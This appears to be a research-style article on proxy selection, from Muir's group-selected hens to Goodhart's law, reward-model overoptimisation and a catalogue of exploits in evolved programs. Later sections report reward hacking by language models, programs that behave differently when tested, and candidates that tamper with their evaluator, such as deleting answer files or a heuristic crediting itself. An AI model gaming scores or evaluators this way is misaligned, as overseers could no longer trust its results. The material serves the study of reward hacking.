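In 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment in selecting hens by group. Each cage held hens with untrimmed beaks from one father's family, and Muir kept or rejected the family based on the whole cage's performance. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), he reported that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, while eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

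These figures come from different years, and deaths from pecking depend heavily on light, crowding and climate, so breeding may not explain the whole change. A later test gives better evidence because it compared Muir's hens directly with an unselected control line from the same original stock and with the commercial line, which had been through about 20 more years of selection. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the control hens the fewest. In cages of 12, Muir's hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in these cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of Muir's.

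The commercial line had improved by the measure its breeders used, but its hens had apparently become more dangerous to one another. Selection in single cages could not act directly on pecking, so the most likely explanation is a correlated response, in which some genes that raised a hen's output when she was alone also made her more harmful to other hens when they shared a cage. But the commercial breeding was not a controlled experiment, and other differences between the lines may have contributed. The test also used bright light and hens with untrimmed beaks, whereas commercial farms dimmed the lights and trimmed beaks to prevent deaths from pecking.

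Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper, found a matching difference in behaviour. In cages of 12, Muir's hens fought less than the control hens, and the commercial hens fought most. But the males of Muir's line were more aggressive than the control males. The selection cages had held only hens, so a male's aggression had not counted against his family.

### Why selecting whole cages worked

The geneticist Bruce Griffing had explained in the 1960s why selecting individuals could fail. A gene can have a direct effect on the animal that carries it and a social effect on each of its companions. In a cage of n animals, its total effect is

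direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs but makes each of her eight cage mates lay 2 fewer. Selection on individual output favours the gene because its carrier lays more than her neighbours. But the cage produces 6 fewer eggs overall, so selection on the cage's output works against the gene. Muir corrected the score by including the harm a hen did to others.

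Family cages helped because sisters often share genes. If pecking runs in a family, the whole cage suffers, and differences between cages are a better guide to the genes that selection will pass on. Ellen and colleagues find that group selection works efficiently only when cage mates are related closely enough.

Muir later tested the effect of relatedness separately, using Japanese quail in cages of 16. He selected two lines for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method on individual birds. Birds in one line were caged with half-siblings, and birds in the other with random cage mates. The family line gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, while the random line gained 0.13 grams, which was not clearly different from zero. Mortality was also lower in the family line, at 6.6% versus 8.5%. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison with commercial hens, because the two lines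 had the same measured trait and selection method and differed only in how cage mates were assigned.

Selecting whole families increases inbreeding. The improvement may also be hard to transfer. When breeders crossed Muir's line with a commercial line, the offspring's mortality and aggression were closer to the commercial line's, which is a serious drawback because the industry often sells crossbred hens. Breeding companies have nevertheless adopted the principle. Lohmann Breeders' *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens* reports that the company has for decades selected birds partly on feather condition and deaths from cannibalism among their relatives in group cages. Hendrix Genetics' *Selecting for improved animal welfare contributes to more sustainable production of eggs* credits selection that includes social effects with halving mortality over two decades.

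Some traits did not change in these experiments. In Muir's line, average egg weight stayed the same while the number of eggs more than doubled. In another experiment, researchers bred one line of chickens for a high level of a stress hormone during social conflict and another for a low level. The two lines did not differ in their hormonal response to a non-social stress, so selecting for the low level had not made the birds calmer in general.

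### What the equation cannot predict

The Price equation is true by definition, and critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions but defends it as a general definition of selection. Once the copies and traits are known, the equation accounts exactly for the change over one generation. A designer cannot use it to predict which unmeasured traits will covary with the score, or to explain why they do.

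The covariances in one generation predict later generations only if they stay the same, a limit that *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses under the name "dynamical insufficiency". They usually change, because selection changes the population. Suppose the four programs continue under the same rule with perfect copying: the lowest scorer leaves no copies, the highest leaves two and the others leave one each, with ties settled at random. Mean quality falls by 0.25 in the first generation, 0.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, while the mean score rises by 1.75, 1 and 0.75. Both averages then stop changing, because every program is a copy of D. Projecting the first generation's loss over all three generations would have predicted a total fall in quality of 0.75, half the actual fall of 1.5.

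A covariance measured in one population may also be wrong for another. Ellen and colleagues used genetic measurements from hens to predict the effect of selecting individuals for survival when their cage mates were unrelated. They predicted that purebred hens would gain 9.7 days of life and crossbred hens would lose 8.1. In the crossbreds, genes that helped a hen survive tended to shorten the lives of her cage mates. Breeders who select by DNA face a related problem. In simulations, their predictions lose accuracy rapidly once selection begins, so they have to keep measuring the animals themselves.

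## When does harder selection on a proxy make the real result worse?

In the last section's example, program D had the highest score but the lowest quality, so the population got worse when D left the most copies. Harder selection gives the top scorers an even larger share of the copies, so whether it helps depends on how good those top scorers are. A score can track quality over most of its range but not at the very top.

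### Four ways a score stops tracking the aim

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. It starts with a simple kind of selection that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold. It mentions evolution as another important case, in which the survivors of one round affect which candidates appear in the next.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a score is the true value plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. If a team times programs on a shared computer, the program with the best time is probably fast, but it probably also ran when the computer was less busy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which correlates only imperfectly with ability.

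*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes candidates outside the range in which anyone has observed how the score relates to the aim. Suppose a company selects for short programs because its shorter programs have fewer bugs. The search will soon produce programs with no error checks, and the shortest possible program is an empty file. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule to the ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change in extreme cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

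*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a change raises the score without improving the thing it measures. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything. Picking among existing candidates cannot do this by itself, but mutation can. If programs get higher scores for logging fewer errors, a mutation that turns off the log will raise the score but leave the errors in place.

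*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with a goal of its own. If a company chooses AI models by a public benchmark, developers who want its business have a reason to train for that benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant also tell the story, which may not be true, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them.

These mechanisms often occur together. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score is imperfect, but it is the easiest to correct for, because a designer who knows the typical size of the errors can discount high scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because ordinary candidates show few signs of it.

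### When the result lags behind the score but still improves

Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). On average, the top-scoring candidate out of 100 then has a score of about 3.55 and a true value of about 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to about 5.45 and 2.72.

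These figures follow from the standard deviation of the sum, which is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True value and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of that score. In general, the true value's share of the score is its variance divided by the score's variance. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, that share would be a quarter, and the winners would have true values of about 1.25 and 1.93.

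A designer who trusted these scores would overestimate the winner by a factor of two, and the gap between score and true value widens as the search grows. But a larger search still produces a better candidate. The returns diminish quickly because the largest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. Doubling the true value of 2.72 would take nearly 100 trillion candidates.

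### When a few errors are enormous

Now keep the true values as they were and change only the errors. Suppose every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x². One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. The average true value of the winner changes as follows:

| Candidates | With normal errors | With occasional enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
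| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.03 |

With the enormous errors, the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 177 on average, and nearly all of that is error. A true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates, so a score of 100 almost always belongs to an ordinary candidate with a huge error. Picking the top scorer from 10,000 candidates is hardly better than picking one at random, and clearly worse than picking the better of two.

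*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for selection that keeps only candidates above a threshold on the proxy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of the unselected population as the threshold rises without limit. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little stronger than the result, since selection loses all its gains but does not push the average below its starting point.

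The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value, that its tail meets a condition slightly stricter than being heavy, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The last condition matters because, if true values could be as extreme as errors, a huge score might well reflect a high true value. Kwa and colleagues also proved that harder selection raises the true value without limit if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail is light enough, and the true value has no upper limit.

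Similarly, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when power-law errors such as those in the table have a thicker tail than the true value, the two are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues checked two public reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and a program that searched for text with extreme rewards found only modest ones. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, although the researchers measured the rewards and not the errors. Scores from other sources may be heavy-tailed. Financial returns are, for example, so a trading program's profit in one test period could be mostly luck.

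Kwa and colleagues suggest that designers can sometimes rescale a heavy-tailed reward to make it light-tailed. This can help methods that use the size of the reward, but it doesn't help best-of-n or tournament selection, which use only the order. For example, taking the logarithm of every score leaves the same candidate on top. Capping the scores changes the result by creating ties at the cap, but a capped trading score would also no longer reward an enormous gain more than a large one.

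In gradient-based training, developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can still get a very high average reward while hardly changing, by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous reward. Best-of-n partly avoids this problem because it can only select such an answer if one appears among the n samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how inflated the selected answer's score can be, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

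### When the error depends on the candidate

Selection can be unsafe even with light-tailed errors if the errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator measures most candidates perfectly, but adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre candidates, those with true values between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the evaluator looks unbiased. Yet about 1 in 200 candidates is mediocre and scores above 5, while only about 1 in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. As the threshold rises, nearly all the candidates who pass it are mediocre, and their average true value cannot exceed 1.

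The same thing can happen with questions that have right and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a scorer that gives right answers a higher average score but gives wrong answers a wider spread. With a few attempts, the higher average usually decides the winner. With many attempts, the best-scoring answer comes from far out in the tails, where the wrong answers have the advantage. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

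n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 90. If the averages differ by 2, it is about 3,000. The formula is a large-n approximation and does not give the exact best number of attempts, but it shows how sensitive that number is to the quality of the scorer. A modest improvement in the scorer can allow a search more than 30 times as large.

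*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the best stopping point is the peak, which the paper calls the hacking threshold.

### One exploit in ten thousand

In software, the most serious error is often a single exploit. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit that gives it a higher proxy score than any candidate without one, but its true value is 0, the population average. The other candidates follow the mild example, with normally distributed errors.

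| Candidates | Chance that the search contains the exploit | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.0001 |

The first column of results comes from 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n candidates has the exploit. A team that tested this evaluator with 100 candidates would see nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. If it then ran the search with 100,000 candidates, it would almost certainly select the exploit. The team would get no warning from the score, because it would be the highest they had seen.

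Inheritance makes this much worse. A thousand separate best-of-100 searches produce 100,000 candidates, as does one evolutionary run of 100 candidates over 1,000 generations. If each new candidate has a 1-in-10,000 chance of having the exploit, about 10 of the separate searches will select it, and the other 990 will be unaffected. In the evolutionary run, the exploit will turn up after about 100 generations on average, and the candidate that has it will then become a parent.

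With tournaments of two, a candidate that beats all others leaves about two copies per generation while it is rare. Ignoring luck and further mutation, its exploit would spread from 1% of the population to more than 99% in nine generations. Selection would then refine the exploit for most of the run. In terms of the Price equation, a single candidate has created a covariance between the score and the exploit, and selection acts on it in every later generation.

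A lineage can also build up an exploit that no single mutation would produce. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. A candidate in best-of-n needs both at once, a 1 in 100 million chance. But in a lineage, if the first change slightly raises the score by itself, selection will spread it, and each descendant then needs only the second.

The exploit does have to be heritable. Stored test answers pass to every copy, unlike a fast time on a briefly idle computer.

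### How over-optimisation looks in experiments

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers needed a "true" score that they could check thousands of times. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

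They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for the best of 2, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of this distance, two curves described the gain in the gold score, R:

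Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. Both can differ between proxies and between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results well for searches of up to 60,000.

On this curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at about 1,400 answers, but the gain would not disappear until about 200 billion answers. This decline is far gentler than the collapse in the rare-exploit example. The best-of-n curve therefore describes a proxy with many moderate flaws, and it would be a poor guide to an evaluator with one disastrous bug.

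Larger proxies and more training data produced better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors could not explain the decline, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score. Kwa and colleagues think the proxies' errors probably depended on answer quality, so answers with large errors also tended to be bad. They could not rule out heavy tails, because they had tested different reward models from those Gao and colleagues used.

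The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well.

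Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked what the 2022 curves had left open: how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL distance that the designer allows. At first, K sets the limit, which reproduces the √KL growth that Gao and colleagues had seen. Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so sampling vastly more answers than there are comparisons cannot raise this ceiling.

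They tested how the law depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n searches of up to 8,192 answers. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, they could not tell from the data whether √log M or log M fit better. Under either form, large increases in data make a proxy only modestly safer to optimise. In the simplest version of the law, 500 times as many comparisons raise peak gain by only about 40%.

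The older curves still describe how the real result rises and falls for one proxy, and the newer law adds a description of how high the peak can be.

### Is selection more prone to exploits than gradient training?

Reinforcement learning also carries exploits forward, because gradient updates make exploits that earn a high reward more likely to appear in the next batch. Best-of-n is the exception, because every search starts from the same model.

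When Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores followed similar paths, so best-of-n is not safer at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

Qiu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that evolution strategies, which average many randomly altered copies of a model, have an advantage over GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers and based the reward only on length. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes learned to give short strings of nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any penalty and never produced the nonsense.

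The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies average over many copies of the model with slightly altered weights. An exploit that depends on precise weights may fail in most of the copies, so the average moves away from it. GRPO varies individual answers instead, and a single nonsense symbol that happens to score well can be enough to start an exploit. If this explanation is right, evolution strategies should resist fragile exploits but not robust ones. Flattering the user, for example, probably survives small changes to the weights, in which case averaging would favour it.

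The evidence is thin, because it comes from one task, one model and four runs per setting. Later comparisons have mostly addressed other questions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* used no penalty with either method and compared their accuracy and weight changes. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) links the forgetting described earlier to weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's, but forgetting is a different failure from exploiting a score.

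Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared the methods more directly. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations from before anyone had closed their known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies for getting a high score under the rules, a simulator scored them, and successful exploits led to new rules that blocked them. Evolutionary prompting, in which a language model performs crossover and mutation on a population, had the same budget of attempts as reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The methods found the following percentages of the known loopholes:

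| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but evolutionary prompting did equally well on the invented rules and better in the fictional worlds. On the real regulations, 91% of the strategies from reinforcement learning matched a known loophole, compared with 79% of the evolved ones, and a judge rated the evolved strategies as less feasible. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to invented institutional details.

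Evolution found no more distinct loopholes in the real regulations than best-of-n did, which gives little support to the idea that evolution is better at discovering exploits. The test leaves open whether inheritance makes evolution more likely to get stuck on one exploit, because it counts only how many different loopholes a method finds. If every member of a population had inherited the same lucrative exploit, the low count would make the problem look small, although in practice the training would have failed completely.

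Evolved prompts can exploit a score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. In one of the three tasks, the score rewarded sensible answers to users sceptical of AI, but rewarded agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted it. Across the tasks, evolution generally raised the score and lowered the true reward. However, the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for exploits in these runs, because it had seemed reluctant to suggest them.

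GEPA also tended to reach lower scores than reinforcement learning, which used roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. GEPA's weaker optimisation may have limited the damage. Its clear advantage was that the evolved prompts usually described the exploit in plain words, while models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their exploits less consistently in their reasoning.

How often an exploit appears may matter more than the choice of method. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the answers that an automatic checker accepted were wrong before GRPO began. After only 320 training answers, the checker's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of the model's answers that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

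*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run at the other extreme, in which exploitation never became common. Over 300 steps of GRPO, the model produced 76,800 answers, and only 5 used the type of loophole under study. That is about one in 15,000, close to the rate in the worked example, where an evolutionary search that kept its best candidate would need to find the loophole only once.

That comparison is fair only if the exploit outscores every honest candidate. Under a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, a successful exploit scores no higher than a correct answer. When the score is open-ended, as with speed or profit, a single exploit can beat every honest candidate and become the parent of the next generation.

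## What did evolved programs do when their score was wrong?

Researchers were finding exploits in evolved programs long before language models wrote any of the mutations. They mostly shared these findings by word of mouth, because papers usually report only the final, successful runs. Lehman and colleagues collected accounts of the exploits by writing to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. Most of the candidates changed through random mutation and crossover, so those changes were not attempts to cheat.

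The accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, so they are good evidence that the exploits happened. They are little help in estimating how often exploits happen, because the organisers asked for surprises and kept about a third of the submissions. Some of the 32 accounts describe legitimate solutions that nobody had expected rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. They had no measurements to support this, and suggested surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are.

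In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel with 26 stories from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide exploits into those that come from a flawed score and those that come from a flawed environment, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. A finer division by cause is more useful for repairs, because adding a missing requirement to a score is a different job from fixing a simulator.

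### The score left out something obvious

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that controlled their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. A tall body starts with potential energy, so falling produces speed without coordination. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

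Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures for jumping. He first scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached, which produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a tower standing still would get almost nothing. Some of the new creatures improved their measured jump height nearly tenfold, but they did not jump either. Each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and earned a high score in a way that Krcah had not foreseen.

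GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, evolves changes to a program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes several cases in which GenProg exploited its tests. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another case, a web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. GenProg had to pass five tests of normal behaviour, and it closed the hole by removing the POST feature. Adding tests led to better repairs in both cases, and the web server needed only one more.

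GenProg's developers also limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. Some programs then evolved to sleep forever, which uses no processor time.

Deleting a feature does not always matter. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which GenProg closed a security hole in a web server but disabled one kind of text replacement. When the researchers tried the repaired server on past traffic, including 12,000 requests to the affected software, the share of those requests with even slightly different results was not statistically different from zero. Whether such a repair counts as an exploit depends on whether the server's owner needs the missing feature.

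Experts can leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention. Christian Gagné's team evolved a lens system that was twice as good as designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to infer the composition of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as absurd because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

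### The simulator had a bug

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick but smooth stop, so the score rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious.

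Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. The evolved programs produced a force too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero, as a five-digit mileage counter does after 99,999. The simulator then recorded zero force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would probably have torn the plane apart. This experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

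Lehman and colleagues describe several other simulator and game bugs:

| What researchers were evolving | Bug | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimming creatures | Small errors in calculating fast motion added up | Creatures that twitched small body parts and swam impossibly fast | Sims patched the simulator |
| Sims's jumping creatures | The simulator mishandled some collisions between body parts | Creatures that hit themselves and shot into the air | Sims patched the simulator |
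| Soft robots that move quickly | The simulator calculated the motion of small bodies in large time steps, so they could sink into the ground | Tiny robots that vibrated along as the simulator pushed them back out | Researchers added damping, raised the minimum size and changed the time steps |
| Video game robots that walk around walls | A little-known fault in the game engine | Robots that wiggled straight up the walls | The developers closed the loophole |
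| A player for the Atari game Q\*bert | After a certain sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the next level | A player that kept collecting points and scored nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000 | None reported |

A model can also be accurate for every case its makers had in mind and still fail when a search uses it as the score. William Punch worked with physicists to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search produced low-energy results that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. This is extremal Goodhart, because the search left the range of arrangements for which the model was reliable.

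Some simulators are neural networks that have learned to imitate another environment. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved a small controller to play the video game Doom inside a learned model of the game. In some early runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, or that could make a fireball vanish as it began to form. These tricks don't work in the real game. They were easier to find because the controller had access to the model's internal state.

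Bugs in physics simulations still surprise researchers. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a research group at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student's first experiment with soft robots and a standard genetic algorithm. The best score rose over the generations and then levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The student's supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot had exploited a bug in the simulation to fly away.

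### The test contained an unintended pattern

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network controlled a simulated agent that had to eat food and avoid poison. Each generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so a network could not inherit the answers and had to learn them during its lifetime.

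The experiment evolved high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. It always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to treat each item as the opposite of the last. The researchers removed this shortcut by randomising the order. Held-out tasks with new objects would not have revealed it if they had kept the alternating order.

In *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a simulated bacterium moved around a dish under two forces. A simple guidance system pushed it roughly towards food, and an evolving controller that could use sensors supplied the other force. The experiment had no explicit score. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller's lifetime ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. Controllers that kept the bacterium near food therefore left more descendants.

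Selection favoured a nearly constant backward push, although Shkolnikov had expected controllers to steer by their sensors. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped changing, and the push and the guidance system together kept the body just inside the feeding area. A constant force that used no sensors produced the same benefit, so sensor use could not explain the improvement. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did even better, so the search had found an accessible solution rather than the best one.

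The push worked only because the guidance was always fairly accurate. Shkolnikov designed a second environment with out-of-date guidance, and controllers there evolved to use the food sensor. The share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86% across the runs.

### The test differed from real conditions

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (programs that copy themselves) evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to exclude this effect. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

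Copying speeds stayed level at first but later began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The rule deleted only mutants that copied too fast, so an organism that did not copy itself at all passed the test.

Ofria's test deleted fast mutants that showed their speed under the test inputs and kept those that did not, so in effect he was selecting for organisms that behaved differently when tested. Lehman and colleagues compare this behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator, but it doesn't require the organisms to have any goal of deceiving the test.

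Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. If ten such mutants arose, the chance that at least one would pass was 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A mutant that passed could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage during the actual run, instead of in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

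Physical experiments can have a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues describe how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would generate a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, which normally help set the rhythm. The score rewarded circuits for producing any output, having the right frequency and keeping a steady rhythm, measured over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady just long enough for the measurement.

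### Candidates could interfere with the evaluator

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the evaluator had nothing to compare outputs against and gave every candidate a perfect score. This did more damage than an ordinary exploit, because selection could no longer distinguish better programs from worse ones.

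*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes an older program, Eurisko, that could change its own code. It was designed to discover new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide its search. Existing heuristics guided many of the changes, so Eurisko's mutations were less random than those in the other experiments. Each heuristic had a number called its Worth. A new heuristic, H59, quickly reached 999, nearly the highest Worth possible, and at first Lenat could not understand what it was doing so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

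Lenat found this kind of exploit particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually fixed the problem by adding a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Eurisko's best-known success also relied on loopholes. In 1981, it designed a fleet that won a tournament of the war game Traveller. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat's aim was to win the tournament, so this was not an exploit from his point of view, but the organisers changed the rules for the following year. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit, partly because he checked the results after every 12 hours or so of running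 and removed heuristics he thought were bad.

### How researchers noticed and repaired exploits

Researchers fixed most of these exploits after looking at what the candidates were doing. Many fixes were simple, such as shuffling the food and poison or letting a creature settle before timing it. Lehman and colleagues report that a better-designed score or a ban on certain behaviour eventually stopped all the GenProg exploits. But Ofria needed several attempts, and Punch's physicists gave up. Neither collection reports a fix for Krcah's toppling poles, the 20-metre lens, the piles of rock or the radio.

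Suspicious scores sometimes revealed the exploit. Feldt's landings were implausibly good early on, Krcah's jumpers improved nearly tenfold, and GenProg's scores suddenly became perfect. But the flying robot's scores looked normal, and the problem was visible only in the video.

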